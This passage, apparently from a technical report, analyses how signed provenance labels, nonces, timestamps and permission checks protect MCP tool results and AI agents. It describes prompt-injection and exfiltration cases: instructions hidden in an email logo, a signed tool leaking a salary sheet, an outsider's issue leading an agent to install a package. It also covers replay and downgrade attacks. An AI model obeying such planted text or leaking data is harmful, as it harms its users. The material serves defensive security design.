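The larger numbers add little, because the model had no private key and so couldn't produce a valid signature, and the tool check accepts only exact matches. The adversarial testing did expose a flaw in how an earlier version tied an assertion to a server's address.

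The signed assertion doesn't help to judge a particular result, because the publisher signs it before the result exists. The same document applies whether GitHub's server later returns a maintainer's comment or the outsider's issue. The clearance level concerns what data the server may receive, not how far its output should influence an agent. Metere says that mcp-attested doesn't inspect content or stop an admitted server from misbehaving within its permitted tools. The assertion also has no expiry date of its own, and there is no way yet to revoke a compromised key online.

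*Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) describes a signed tool that leaks data. The tool extracts text from documents as advertised, but it keeps a salary sheet from an earlier call and hides it in the next request to an outside text-recognition service that it is allowed to use. The publisher's signature covers the hidden code too. The tool leaked data in all three trials with signature checks, and in all three with Meta's MCPGuard-Dynamic, which restricts where a tool may connect. It leaked nothing when the researchers ran each call in a fresh copy of the tool that held only data the destination was allowed to see.

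### How labels go wrong without forgery

A label can be wrong even if no component is compromised and every signature is valid. One cause is an overly coarse labeling rule. GitHub's Agentic Workflows grades everything in a private repository as "approved". If an employee pastes a customer's email into a private issue, the customer's text gets that grade too.

A tool that stores data between calls can cause the same problem for confidentiality labels. Some systems label a tool's reply based only on the current call's inputs. Aun and colleagues stored a personnel record in one call and retrieved it in another whose inputs were all public. The system treated the reply as public and allowed it to go to a public destination, but refused when a rule carried over the stored data's label.

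A guard would also give content posted from a stolen account the same grade as its owner's content. For example, the attacker who stole a token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation could have posted comments that a guard would have rated highly.

Summaries are harder to trace than copied text, so software that looks for copies may not connect the triage agent's summary to the outsider's issue. The propagation rule still covers the summary, but only if its label stays attached when another agent receives it.

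*Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of handoff by hiding instructions in the logo of an email signature. When a tool decoded the image, one agent passed the text to another, which treated it as ordinary agent output. All the attacks succeeded against the undefended system, and 62.5% got past a keyword scanner.

Their defence attaches an HMAC-protected "untrusted" label as soon as a tool decodes hidden content. Checking that a label was valid was not enough, because a compromised agent could present a valid "trusted" label that belonged to an unrelated value. The trusted software between the agents and their tools therefore keeps its own record of what has entered each agent's context and bases its decisions on that record. No attack succeeded against the full defence. Ordinary tracking without an HMAC worked equally well inside one trust domain but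 failed when the label passed through a compromised relay. This result supports signing labels that cross a trust boundary.

A summary can also name the wrong source. *ProvenanceGuard* (Alvarez, Rajan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent attributes a drug's effect on mortality to a patient's chart, although the evidence came from a clinical trial. The triage agent could likewise write, wrongly, that a maintainer recommends the helper package, and a signature on the summary would not correct the error.

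Software can catch some of these errors. ProvenanceGuard, a checker that matches each statement in an answer to the tool output behind it, chose the right source for 85.8% of eligible claims in one medical test. On a harder test with many similar sources, it correctly identified both the source and its relation to the claim 22.9% of the time. These figures measure the checker's accuracy, not how often agents misattribute claims.

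### PACE: checking the action as well as the source

A host can limit the damage from a wrong label by checking what the agent is about to do. In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that vetting a tool in advance can't replace this check. They describe two email add-ons with identical code that sends whatever text the model supplies. One add-on's instructions tell the model to fill in a template, while the other's tell it to copy a password. A reviewer can't tell the add-ons apart by inspecting their code, and each could carry a valid signature from its publisher.

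PACE decides immediately before each tool call:

1. It freezes the call's arguments and matches them to data the agent has received.
2. It looks for a path from untrusted or protected data to an unsafe effect, and for a way to cut that path, which usually means blocking the call.
3. It checks the call's operation, target and arguments against permissions derived from the user's authenticated request. Text from the model can't widen those permissions.
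4. It allows, changes or blocks the call, and records the outcome for later decisions.

In the tested version, a call that passes the permission check can go ahead even if the source check would have blocked it. If the contractor's user had authorised changes to existing code but no new packages, PACE should refuse to install the helper package even if its summary had a false "trusted" label. If the request was broad enough to cover the installation, the permission check wouldn't stop it.

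Li and colleagues tested PACE on eight benchmarks with three models. PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in another 14. With GPT-5.6 Luna on the AgentDojo benchmark, the most effective type of attack succeeded every time against the undefended agent and 8.1% of the time against PACE. The score for ordinary tasks fell only from 73.8% to 72.1%. PACE did worse against the enhanced attacks in the InjecAgent benchmark, 30.8% of which succeeded with the same model. In a small test with attacks that adapted to the defence, 21 of 30 succeeded against the undefended agent and none against PACE.

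Li and colleagues also ran the parts separately on a smaller set of cases with the Qwen-3.8-27B model. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the score for ordinary tasks:

| Benchmark | No defence | Source tracking only | Permission check only | Full PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 37.4% / 76.8% | 0% / 13.6% | 0% / 64.6% | 0% / 67.2% |
| PASB | 41.4% / 100% | 31.0% / 0% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
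| AgentDyn | 25.0% / 66.7% | 0% / 0% | 1.7% / 36.7% | 0% / 33.3% |

Source tracking alone made the agent nearly useless, because so much legitimate work depends on outside data. The permission check provided most of the security with a much smaller loss of usefulness, although even full PACE halved the score for ordinary tasks on the AgentDyn cases. The security gains didn't come from signing tool results, since the tested version ran in a single process and Li and colleagues propose MACs only for a version spread across several machines.

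PACE still assumes that labels are correct at the source. Its text matching detects exact copies and simple encodings such as base64, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that it can miss paraphrases, translations, short fragments and text the model recreates. The triage agent's summary is a paraphrase, so PACE could fail to identify its source.

### Accountability for a wrong label

A signature makes the issuer accountable for a label, even though it can't make the label correct. If the project's gateway signed the helper-package summary as "trusted", the contractor could prove to anyone that the label came from the project's key, which a shared-key MAC would not allow. The contractor could then demand a correction or stop accepting the project's labels, which gives the project a reason to assign labels carefully.

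This benefit comes after the coding agent has installed the package, and it depends on what the label means. If the label is just "trusted", the project could answer that it followed its own rules and made a reasonable judgement. A more specific statement, such as "the author had no earlier contributions when we graded this issue", would be easier to disprove. If an attacker misused the signing service, the signature would identify the project's key but not the person responsible.

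A signature provides stronger accountability when it comes with evidence of what the tool did. Aun and colleagues run extra copies of a tool with and without the data that a destination is not allowed to receive. If the copies make different requests, the system replays the call to find the cause and saves the evidence. Anyone can then rerun the same signed release and confirm that it used forbidden data. In their tests, the system produced this proof for three of four suspicious releases, and checking it took about a third of a second. The method works only for tools that the host runs itself and that behave consistently when replayed, so it would not cover a remote server such as GitHub's.

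## How a receiver checks a signed result, and what the checks cost

When the contractor's host receives a signed summary from the project, it must verify the signature and also check that the message is new, that the project meant it for this host, and that it answers the host's own request. These last three checks are easier to get wrong than the signature check, and they account for much of the overhead.

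Sharif's MCPS, the proposed protocol that signs every MCP message, describes its checks in enough detail to test them. It is an individual Internet-Draft, now at version 01 (August 2026). Anyone can submit such a draft to the IETF, so MCPS has no status as a standard.

### How MCPS signs a message

MCP messages use JSON-RPC, a format in which each request has an `id` and the reply repeats it. To sign a message, the sender:

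1. generates a nonce of 16 random bytes and notes the time
2. writes the complete JSON-RPC message in canonical form, using the same JCS rules as AEX, and computes its hash
3. puts the hash, the nonce, the time and the ID of its own "passport" into a small JSON object, also in canonical form
4. signs that object with ECDSA P-256, a common elliptic-curve signature algorithm
5. adds the nonce, time, passport ID and signature to the message in a field called `mcps`.

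In symbols:

message hash = SHA-256(JCS(message))

signature = Sign(private key, JCS({message hash, nonce, passport ID, time}))

The passport is a certificate that ties the sender's public key to a name and one web address, called its origin. A trust authority, which any organisation can run, signs the passport. If the project puts its provenance label in the result's `_meta` field, the message hash binds the label to the text.

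### How the receiver checks it

The receiver works through these checks in order and rejects the message if any of them fails:

1. The `mcps` field is present and complete.
2. The time is within the permitted window.
3. The nonce is not in the receiver's store of nonces it has already seen.
4. The passport is valid, hasn't expired and has the right origin. At the highest of MCPS's trust levels, the receiver also checks that the authority hasn't revoked it.
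5. The passport's trust level meets the receiver's minimum.
6. The signature verifies against a hash that the receiver computes for itself.

The receiver then stores the nonce. Checking the time and nonce first lets it discard old and repeated messages without doing any cryptography.

### Why the receiver has to remember nonces

By default, MCPS accepts a message for 300 seconds after its timestamp, plus 60 seconds to allow for differences between clocks. An operator can set the window to anything from 30 seconds to an hour.

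The timestamp and nonce checks depend on each other. Without timestamps, the receiver would have to store every nonce forever, and without nonces, an attacker could replay a message freely for six minutes. The receiver therefore has to store each nonce for as long as the timestamp check would accept the message. If it deleted the nonce after two minutes, an attacker could replay the message for another four.

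Counting that time from the message's timestamp is safest. If the sender's clock runs a minute fast, a message stamped 12:01 arrives at 12:00. It stays acceptable until 12:07, but a receiver that keeps nonces for six minutes after arrival deletes the message's nonce at 12:06.

The order of MCPS's steps leaves another gap, because the receiver looks up the nonce early but stores it last. If two copies of a message arrive at the same moment, two workers can each find the nonce unused, verify the signature and accept the message. To prevent this, the receiver has to check and record the nonce in a single atomic operation. Microsoft's *agentmesh 3.7.0*, part of its governance toolkit, verifies the MAC first, then checks and records the nonce under one lock.

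The receiver should also record the nonce only after verification. Otherwise, an attacker could copy the nonce from a genuine message still in transit and send it with junk, and the receiver would then reject the genuine message as a repeat.

A lock works only inside one program, so multiple copies of a gateway need a shared database that can insert a nonce only if it is absent. MCPS also permits a Bloom filter, a compact structure that sometimes reports a new value as already stored, causing the receiver to reject a genuine message. As a last resort, a full store may drop its least recently used nonces, but an attacker can then replay the messages that contained them.

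The receiver has to remember the nonce rather than the whole message because an attacker can change an ECDSA signature without the key and still have it be valid. A signature is a pair of numbers (r, s), and if (r, s) is valid, so is (r, n − s), where n is a constant of the curve. A receiver that compared whole messages would treat the altered copy as new. Under MCPS, signers are also supposed to use only the smaller of the two values of s.

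### A replay against a second gateway

Suppose the contractor has two gateways, East and West, each with its own nonce store. Both fetch replies from the project's web address, where an outside hosting company runs a proxy. The project signs its replies before they reach the proxy, where TLS ends. An attacker has taken over the proxy.

East looks after an old product and asks the project which version of a library the product needs. A maintainer answers "version 2", and the answer arrives with a "trusted" label and a valid signature. An attacker keeps a copy. Three minutes later, West asks the same question about a new product, for which version 2 is unsafe, and the attacker sends West the signed copy of East's answer.

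The message passes every check. It is recent enough, and West has never seen the nonce. The passport's origin is the project's web address, which is where West connected. The signature verifies because nobody has changed the message. The reply's `id` must also match West's request, but this check is weak. The official TypeScript and Python kits number their requests with a simple counter, according to *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), so two gateways can easily use the same number.

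The origin doesn't help because a result's origin identifies the server that sent it, and both gateways use the same server. The origin is more useful on requests, where a client's passport names the server the client intends to contact, so a server at a different address would reject a copied request.

A nonce store shared by East and West would catch the copy if East received the message first. But the store only detects repeated messages, so it would miss a message meant for East that the attacker withheld and delivered only to West.

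MCPS has an optional defence called TLS channel binding, in which the signer includes a value derived from its current TLS session and the receiver compares it with the value from its own session. West would then reject East's answer, but it would also reject genuine answers, because the project and West each have a separate TLS session with the proxy. Channel binding works on a direct connection, where TLS already protects the message from intermediaries.

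| Replay attempt | Does basic MCPS stop it? |
|---|---|
| The same gateway gets the message again two minutes later | Yes, by the nonce |
| The same gateway gets it again the next day | Yes, by the timestamp |
| The same gateway gets two copies at once | Not reliably |
| A second gateway with its own nonce store gets a copy within six minutes | No |
| Only the second gateway gets the message | No, even with a shared nonce store |
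| A server at another address presents the message as its own | Yes, by the passport's origin |

The project can close this gap without changing MCPS. It could name the intended recipient in `_meta`, which the message hash covers along with the rest of the message, and each gateway could reject messages addressed to another. Both sides would have to agree on that rule, since MCPS doesn't define it.

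A receiver that checks each signature separately can also miss copies. In the billing system that Du and colleagues studied, a broker could replace one genuine receipt with a copy of another. Every receipt on the bill would verify and the total would add up, but the customer would pay for one call twice. Their auditor therefore requires exactly one receipt for each call that the provider accepted.

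### The fields a signed label needs

Each field in a signed label prevents a particular misuse:

| Field | Misuse it prevents | What the receiver compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Content hash | Moving the label to other text | A hash of the text it received |
| Label | Changing "untrusted" to "trusted" | Its policy for that label |
| Issuer | Passing off a label from someone with no authority to grade this source | Its own list of issuers and keys |
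| Recipient | Sending East's answer to West | Its own name |
| Request answered | Using a genuine answer to a different question | A hash of the request it sent |
| Run | Reusing a label from an earlier task | Its own record of the current run |
| Issue time | Presenting an old message as new | Its clock |
| Expiry | Relying on a grade for too long | Its clock |

For a summary that the contractor asked for, the signed object might look like this:

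```
{
  "content_hash": "sha256:9f2c...",
  "label": { "integrity": "untrusted",
             "confidentiality": "public" },
  "issuer": "project-gateway",
  "recipient": "contractor-west",
  "request_hash": "sha256:41ab...",
  "run": "fix-large-files-0312",
  "issued_at": "2026-12-04T18:00:00Z",
  "expires_at": "2026-12-05T06:00:00Z"
}
```

A live message also needs a nonce. The request hash should cover the tool's name and arguments but not the `id`, because an MCP client that retries a request has to give it a new one. Two requests with the same tool name and arguments therefore have the same hash, so an old answer could be passed off as the answer to a new request. As in AEX, the client can prevent this by putting a fresh nonce in its request and requiring the signer to include it.

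MCP already has a similar design for another purpose. When a tool needs to ask the user something before it can finish, the server hands its working state to the client, which returns it with the answer. MCP's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* requires servers to treat the returned state as if an attacker controlled it. Servers must protect its integrity if it can affect access or business decisions, and should tie it to the user and the original request and make it expire soon.

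Model Context Protocol's *request_state* describes how the official Python kit does all of this with a sealed envelope. The envelope contains the issue time, the expiry (ten minutes later by default), the method, the tool's name, a hash of its arguments, the intended service and the user. Including the service's name stops a service from accepting state sealed by another service with the same key. A provenance label needs nearly the same fields. The main difference is that one operator both seals and opens this envelope, so a shared secret key is enough. Model Context Protocol also warns that these fields don't guarantee that an envelope is used only once, so the server has to keep its own record to ensure that.

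In the vendor Vouched's format for signed results, the signature covers a hash of the tool call's method, parameters and result, plus a nonce for each call. This ties the result to a specific call. The audience field names the server, so West couldn't tell from that field that a result was meant for East.

Naming a recipient in a signed result prevents sharing. In the current version of MCP, a server can mark a list of tools or the contents of a resource as "public", which lets a shared cache keep one copy for many clients, but a copy signed for East would be useless to West. For data that anyone may use, the issuer could leave out the recipient and rely on the content hash and a short expiry.

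### Results read hours later

The contractor's workflow might save a summary at 6 p.m. for an agent that starts work at 2 a.m. The agent's host would reject the summary even with the longest window MCPS allows. A longer window would help little, because it would also give an attacker more time to replay the message to other receivers.

Nonces are also a poor fit for stored results. If the agent crashes at 2:05 and reads the summary again at 2:10, the host has already recorded the nonce and treats a normal retry as an attack. The receiver should instead check the nonce once, when the message arrives, and use other checks when the agent is about to act:

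- The signature still verifies and the label hasn't expired.
- The run in the label matches the current task.
- The source hasn't changed since the project graded it.

The run identifier is the main protection against replay. The contractor's host creates it when it starts the task and sends it to the project, which includes it in the signed label. If a maintainer's year-old advice is replayed, it carries the identifier of a task that finished a year ago, which doesn't match the current one. An unsolicited summary from the project has no run identifier yet, so the contractor should keep the nonce until the label expires.

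The contractor must also ensure that a retry doesn't repeat the action. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Deploying MCP 2026-07-28 Servers on AWS*, a reference design, shows one way to do this for requests. The client gives each operation a key, and the server saves the key's hash and its response in the same database transaction as the change itself. If the client repeats the request, the server returns the saved response, or an error if the input has changed. The contractor could use the run identifier in such a key, but a package installation happens outside the database, so it can't be part of the same transaction.

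That design also checks expiry in its own code, because its database deletes expired records late. The contractor's host needs to check each label's expiry for the same reason.

A signature stays valid when the source changes. If the outsider edits the issue after the project signs the label, the summary no longer describes the issue, but the label still verifies. The project could also sign the time of the issue's last edit, which the host could compare with GitHub's current value. That comparison wouldn't reveal a change in the project's opinion of the author, so the host would also have to ask the project's gateway for the current grade. If the host can reach neither GitHub nor the gateway, the label's lifetime should be no longer than the contractor is willing to rely on an outdated grade.

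MCP's own freshness hint won't supply that expiry. The July version requires a lifetime on lists and resource contents, but not on ordinary tool results (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

### MCP without sessions or a handshake

Until July 2026, an MCP client and server began with an `initialize` handshake, in which they agreed on a protocol version and optional features. The server could then give the client a session ID to send with later requests. The current version of MCP has no handshake or session ID. Each request includes its own protocol version and features, and any copy of the server can answer it.

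A signed label can therefore no longer use an MCP session as its run. This is a small loss, because programs never used sessions consistently. Alexander found that ChatGPT opened a new session for every tool call, while most desktop programs kept one open from startup, so a session ID might have covered a single call or a week of unrelated conversations.

Servers that need to keep state between calls now return a handle, such as a shopping basket's ID, which the model copies into its next call. The host should take a run's identifier from its own records rather than from the model, because a planted instruction could cause the model to supply the identifier of a different run.

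A request's `id` used to be unique within a session, but now it only has to differ from the `id`s of the sender's other unanswered requests. A signed reply to request 7 could therefore be accepted as the reply to a later request with the same `id`, which is another reason to sign a hash of the request and a nonce.

Requests also need a shared nonce store more than before. If each copy of a server keeps its own store, an attacker can record a signed request and send it to a second copy. The passport's origin doesn't prevent this, because all the copies share one web address.

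The larger problem is downgrade protection. In a downgrade attack, someone between the two sides tricks them into using weaker security than both support. In MCPS, the client and server state what they support during the handshake. Each then computes and signs a hash of what both sides said:

transcript hash = SHA-256(JCS(client's parameters) ‖ JCS(server's reply))

If an attacker alters the client's supported trust level in transit, the two hashes differ and the connection ends. But the August draft puts all of this in the `initialize` exchange, which MCP had removed three weeks earlier. Two programs that use only the current version of MCP therefore have no handshake in which to run the check.

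The check also had a gap when the handshake existed. An attacker could delete all mention of MCPS from both messages, so each side would conclude that the other didn't support it, and neither would send a signed hash. Sharif lets the client continue without protection in that case, unless someone has configured it to require a minimum level.

The current version of MCP is open to a similar attack. A server that doesn't support the client's version returns an error listing the versions it does support, and the client tries again. Model Context Protocol also describes clients that fall back to the old handshake after such an error. The error is unsigned, so an attacker in a proxy could forge one to make the client use an older version. The client can first ask the server which versions it supports, but the attacker could forge that answer too.

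The contractor's host can avoid this negotiation by storing the project's public key and a fixed rule that every result from the project must carry that key's signature, whatever the server appears to support.

### Harmless changes that break a signature

Two programs can write the same data as different bytes. For example, Node.js writes the number 1.0 as `1`, while Python writes `1.0`. JCS removes such differences, but several ordinary changes still break an MCPS signature:

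- A gateway that sends requests under its own numbers has to change each reply's `id`, which the hash covers.
- A gateway may add tracing information to `_meta`. The July version of MCP documents standard fields for this.
- Some software converts accented letters from one Unicode form to another. They look identical, but JCS leaves text as it is, so the hash changes.
- Many programs can't represent every whole number above 2⁵³ exactly and may change the last digits. Long identifiers are safer as text.

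The draft also says to sort field names by Unicode code point, but the JCS standard sorts them by UTF-16 code unit. The two orders differ for a few combinations of characters, including some with emoji, so two careful programmers could write software that rejects each other's messages.

A more basic problem is that the receiver compares the passport's origin with the address it connected to. If the agent host connects to a gateway at the gateway's own address, the origin in a tool server's passport does not match, and the host rejects every genuine result. MCPS therefore suits a gateway that signs its own messages, but not a tool server whose signed results must be accepted after passing through an ordinary gateway.

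Signing less of the message would prevent most of these failures. If the signature covers the label and a hash of the content, but not the `id` or the tracing fields, a gateway can change those fields without invalidating the signature. The hash must cover everything the model will read, because a result can contain both text and structured data, and an attacker could edit whichever part the hash leaves out.

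The issuer could also send the signed content as a single string. Microsoft's code signs such a string as is. Software that reformats the surrounding JSON doesn't change the string's value, so neither side needs canonicalization rules. But software unfamiliar with the format can't read the message inside.

Home-made canonical rules are risky. The Agentic AI Foundation's sample code sorts field names with a JavaScript function whose order can depend on the computer's language settings. That does little harm when one service makes and checks the hash, but it could cause occasional, hard-to-trace failures when one company makes the hash and another checks it.

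### Time, bytes and storage

The cryptography is fast. Sharif reports less than 2 milliseconds of overhead per message for MCPS, and Guan reports a similar result for AEX, though each measured their own software. An extra 2 milliseconds would add 1% to a website query that takes 200 milliseconds, but would double the time for a local tool that answers in 2 milliseconds.

A complete system adds more processing time than a signature alone. Du and colleagues' billing system, which signs several records per request, spent 54 to 66 milliseconds on each request outside the model. Across five models, its throughput was 94.4% to 107.4% of an unprotected system's. Since signing doesn't make a model faster, the figures above 100% suggest that ordinary variation was about as large as the overhead.

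They also postponed their most expensive proofs until an audit, which cut the time spent during an eight-call test from 1.20 seconds to 8.65 milliseconds. A host can't postpone checking a provenance label this way, because its policy needs the label before the agent acts.

The key's location also affects the delay. A separate signing service adds a network round trip to every result. For its sealed envelopes, the Python kit's documentation recommends keeping the key in memory instead of calling a key service each time. This is faster, but an attacker who takes over the program may be able to copy the key.

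MCPS adds about 280 bytes to each message. Signing every result would add roughly 450 megabytes for the 1.6 million calls that Snap's employees and internal agent made in one week.

Nonces take up very little space. At Snap's average rate, a six-minute window contains about 950 of them, or about 30 kilobytes of text. A service that handled 1,000 results a second would hold 360,000 nonces, about 12 megabytes before the database's own overhead. The main burden is running a store that every copy of the gateway can reach, because the gateways can't safely accept live messages while the store is down.

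### Distributing and revoking keys

A contractor can configure one project's public key by hand, but with many issuers it would rely on trust authorities. MCPS allows a chain of up to five intermediate authorities between a passport and an authority that the receiver already trusts.

Each message contains only the passport's ID, so the receiver must already have the passport or know where to find it. In the August draft, the two sides exchange passports during the handshake. Under the current version of MCP, the contractor must get them from another source, and it must keep old passports as long as it keeps the results they are used to verify.

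Checking for revocation can limit how long a stolen key is useful, but it makes the receiver depend on reaching the authority. MCPS skips this check by default at every trust level except the highest. The draft's sample client passport is valid for six months, so a thief who copied its key on the first day could use it for the full six months. At the highest level, the receiver must check with the authority and may reuse the answer for five minutes by default. If it can't reach the authority once its saved answer expires, it must reject the passport. An outage at the authority would then stop the contractor's agent from accepting any of the project's results.

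One-day passports would be a reasonable compromise. A stolen key would stop working within a day even without a revocation check, but the project would have to renew its passport daily.

Revocation is harder for stored results because a thief can write any issue time into a forged label. If the project announces that someone stole its key on Tuesday, a label dated Monday could have been forged on Wednesday. The contractor can trust the date only if it kept its own record of when the message arrived.

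### Replaceable algorithms

MCPS supports only ECDSA P-256, although Ed25519 is faster. Sharif says one reason for leaving out Ed25519 is that it isn't certified under the US government's FIPS standards, but FIPS 186-5, which the draft cites for P-256, approves both.

Neither would survive a large enough quantum computer. ML-DSA, which the US government standardised in 2024 as FIPS 204, resists the known quantum attacks, but its signatures are much bigger. The standard has three versions of increasing strength. In the last column, the signature is written as text and replaces the one in MCPS's 280-byte envelope:

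| Algorithm | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Added to each message (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 32 | 64 | about 280 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 | about 3,400 |
| ML-DSA-65 | 1,952 | 3,309 | about 4,600 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 | about 6,400 |

An ML-DSA-65 signature is about 52 times the size of an Ed25519 one. For Snap's weekly calls, the extra data would grow from about 450 megabytes to 7.4 gigabytes. That is manageable for a large company, but a one-line weather report would be much smaller than its signature. The host should remove the signature before passing the result to the model, which would otherwise process thousands of meaningless characters.

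Some of MCPS's limits would have to change to support ML-DSA. A passport can't exceed 8,192 bytes, including the keys and signatures of any intermediate authorities. Even with the smallest version of ML-DSA, a passport with one intermediate authority would exceed that limit.

The case for being able to replace an algorithm became stronger on December 5, 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*). They named no algorithms, so readers can't tell from the statement whether P-256 or Ed25519 is affected. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer US post-quantum standards, which include ML-DSA. Both companies now plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027.

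Short-lived labels don't remove the risk of forgery, because the contractor may trust the signing key for months even if each label is valid for only six minutes. Someone who learns to forge that key's signatures can immediately produce fresh labels.

MCPS would add a new algorithm in a later version of the protocol, with a field in each message naming the one in use. This is risky if the receiver relies on that field, because an attacker could name the weakest algorithm the receiver still accepts. The Python kit does not allow its sealed envelopes to name their algorithm. For signed labels, the contractor can record the algorithm next to the project's public key and ignore any algorithm named elsewhere.

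The project can then change algorithms in the order the kit recommends for changing keys. It first gives every receiver the new key, then starts signing with it, and withdraws the old key once the last label signed with it has expired. While a receiver accepts either key, an attacker needs to break only the weaker algorithm. To prevent this, the project can sign each label with both keys during the changeover and have receivers that hold both keys require both signatures. An Ed25519 signature adds only 64 bytes to an ML-DSA one.

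## Telling unsigned hints from signed assertions

A host that verifies signed labels will still receive plenty of unsigned metadata and must decide how to treat it. MCP's developers have argued about this since they introduced tool annotations in March 2025.

### MCP's tool annotations

A provenance label describes the data a tool returned, whereas an annotation describes the tool itself. The server sends annotations with its list of tools, before any call. Apart from a display title, there are four, all optional and each either true or false:

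| Annotation | What it tells the client | Value if missing | What the other value lets a client do |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | false | Skip the confirmation prompt |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes may delete or overwrite data | true | Skip the warning |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call has no further effect | false | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside systems, such as the web | true | Check the output less closely |

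Model Context Protocol requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, but it does not specify how to recognise one. Metere points out that the protocol does not specify which servers a host may use. According to a March 2026 post on the protocol's blog, most clients trust whatever the user has installed.

Justin Spahr-Summers, who co-created MCP, wrote in a review of the original proposal that the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered what a client could do with a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer of Anthropic, who wrote the proposal, went further and argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the title. The developers compromised by calling all annotations hints and letting each client decide how much weight to give them.

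Other developers have found the hints useful anyway. Dumbris (2026), in *MCP Tool Annotations*, reports that Claude Code runs read-only tools in parallel and that VS Code asks the user before running any others. The maintainers say a policy engine can use an imperfect hint alongside other evidence. In *MCP annotations are a UX layer, not a security layer*, gyorgy is more sceptical and values annotations for clearer prompts, but leaves security to sandboxes, network controls and the host's choice of servers.

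The defaults explain much of this disagreement. Each default is the cautious value, so an annotation can change a strict client's behaviour only by making it less cautious. Such a client therefore can't safely use an unknown server's annotations, which supports Spahr-Summers's objection. The same annotations from a company's own server can spare users many needless prompts. Clients that ignore the defaults can gain a warning from `destructiveHint: true`, but a dishonest server would leave it out.

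The maintainers now propose several questions to ask about any new annotation, including whether it is "a hint or a contract". A hint is still useful if some servers get it wrong. An annotation that is useful only when it is true is a contract, and the maintainers would put it in the authorisation layer, the transport or the runtime.

An integrity label can be a hint or a contract, depending on its value. "Untrusted" works as a hint because a mistaken label only makes the host more careful, whereas "trusted" is a contract because the host relies on it when letting the agent do more.

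### SEP-1913: hints on results

MCP's existing annotations on result content cover its intended audience, its priority and when it last changed, but not how far to trust it. Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI want to add that in SEP-1913, one of the protocol's numbered enhancement proposals. Morrow's summary, in a commit listed on the page for SamMorrowDrums (2025), in *SEP-1862*, gives five fields for results:

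- `sensitiveHint`, which can be low, medium or high
- `privateHint`, for private data
- `openWorldHint`, which extends the existing tool hint to results
- `maliciousActivityHint`, for signs of an attack
- `attribution`, for where the data came from.

Requests could carry annotations too, and a mixed result could have a separate set for each item. If a search returned both a maintainer's comment and the outsider's issue, the two could have different labels.

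Dumbris describes how the labels would build up during a session. For results 1 to n, with sensitivity s, privacy hint p and attribution A:

sensitivity = max(s₁, …, sₙ)

private = p₁ ∨ … ∨ pₙ

attribution = A₁ ∪ … ∪ Aₙ

The symbol ∨ means "or", so one private result makes the whole session private. This is safe because "true" is the stricter value of `privateHint`. The same rule would be unsafe for `readOnlyHint`, where "true" is the more permissive value. A sequence with one read-only tool and one that deletes files would count as read-only.

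SEP-1913 is not part of MCP. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, dated April 2026, lists it as a draft and leaves open whether results should have such annotations at all. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) doesn't list it among the changes in July's version. Under MCP's rules, a proposal needs a working prototype and the votes of more than half of the core maintainers. A contributor has submitted a Python version with a policy engine and code for combining labels (kapil8811, in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*). Microsoft also plans to work with the MCP community on a proposal for information-flow labels and policies.

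Acceptance would give servers a common vocabulary, but each label would still be the server's own claim. As gyorgy notes, a server that can send a false tool annotation can send a false `sensitiveHint` just as easily.

### Labels that tighten and labels that loosen

A host can use unsigned hints safely if it lets them add restrictions but never remove any. Let A be the label from an authenticated source, such as the gateway's signed label or a label that arrived directly from the gateway over TLS. If there is no such label, A takes the strictest value. Let H be the unsigned hint. Then:

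effective label = A ⊔ H

This is the rule for combining labels from two sources, and its result is always at least as strict as A. An attacker who forges H can add restrictions, and one who deletes H only returns the host to A.

The strict default is essential, as it was against label stripping in the running example. If a host withheld only data marked private, an attacker could bypass the policy by deleting `privateHint`.

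For a host that treats unlabelled data as untrusted and private, the four basic labels work like this:

| Label | Effect on policy | Result of forging it | Accept it unsigned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| untrusted | Tightens: a person must approve actions based on the data | Needless approval requests | Yes |
| trusted | Loosens: the agent may act on the data by itself | The outsider's issue could lead to an installation without approval | No |
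| private | Tightens: the agent may not send the data to outsiders | The agent refuses to share harmless data | Yes |
| public | Loosens: the agent may send the data anywhere | Confidential data could leak | No |

Reader lists follow the same rule. If the authenticated list is {Alex, Priya} and an attacker sends {Alex, Marco}, only Alex may read the data, so the attacker has removed Priya's access without giving Marco any.

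When no authenticated label exists, the strict default already applies, so an unsigned warning changes nothing. Warnings matter when the authenticated label rates content as more trustworthy than it is. For example, GitHub's Agentic Workflows would rate the customer's email "approved" when it is pasted into a private issue. If the tool server recognised the email and added an "untrusted" hint, the host could lower the rating without knowing whether the hint was genuine.

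Whether a forged hint loosens or tightens a host's policy depends on the policy as well as the hint's wording. GitHub's MCP server labels content from private repositories both "private" and "trusted". If a host inferred "trusted" from "private", a forged "private" hint would loosen its policy. If a host kept private results out of its logs, an attacker could use the same hint to hide evidence. Each check should therefore use only its own label, and a hint should never switch off another safeguard.

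This rule applies differently to Microsoft's suggestions for using tool annotations. Labelling the output of open-world tools "untrusted" only tightens policy, so the host can accept the annotation from any server. Allowing every call to a tool annotated as read-only and closed-world loosens policy, so the host should do that only for a server it trusts.

The same limit applies to SEP-1862, another of Morrow's proposals. A tool that can both read and delete files must be marked as destructive, so users see a prompt even for harmless reads. Under SEP-1862, the client would first send the server the intended arguments, and the server could reply that this call is read-only. That reply would remove a prompt, so the client should accept it only from an authenticated server it trusts.

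An operator can also check a hint and vouch for it. Dumbris proposes that a proxy watch what a tool does, derive annotations from that behavior, and flag any later change in the server's own annotations. The label then comes from the operator's proxy, although the tool may behave differently once the observation ends.

### The cost of strict defaults

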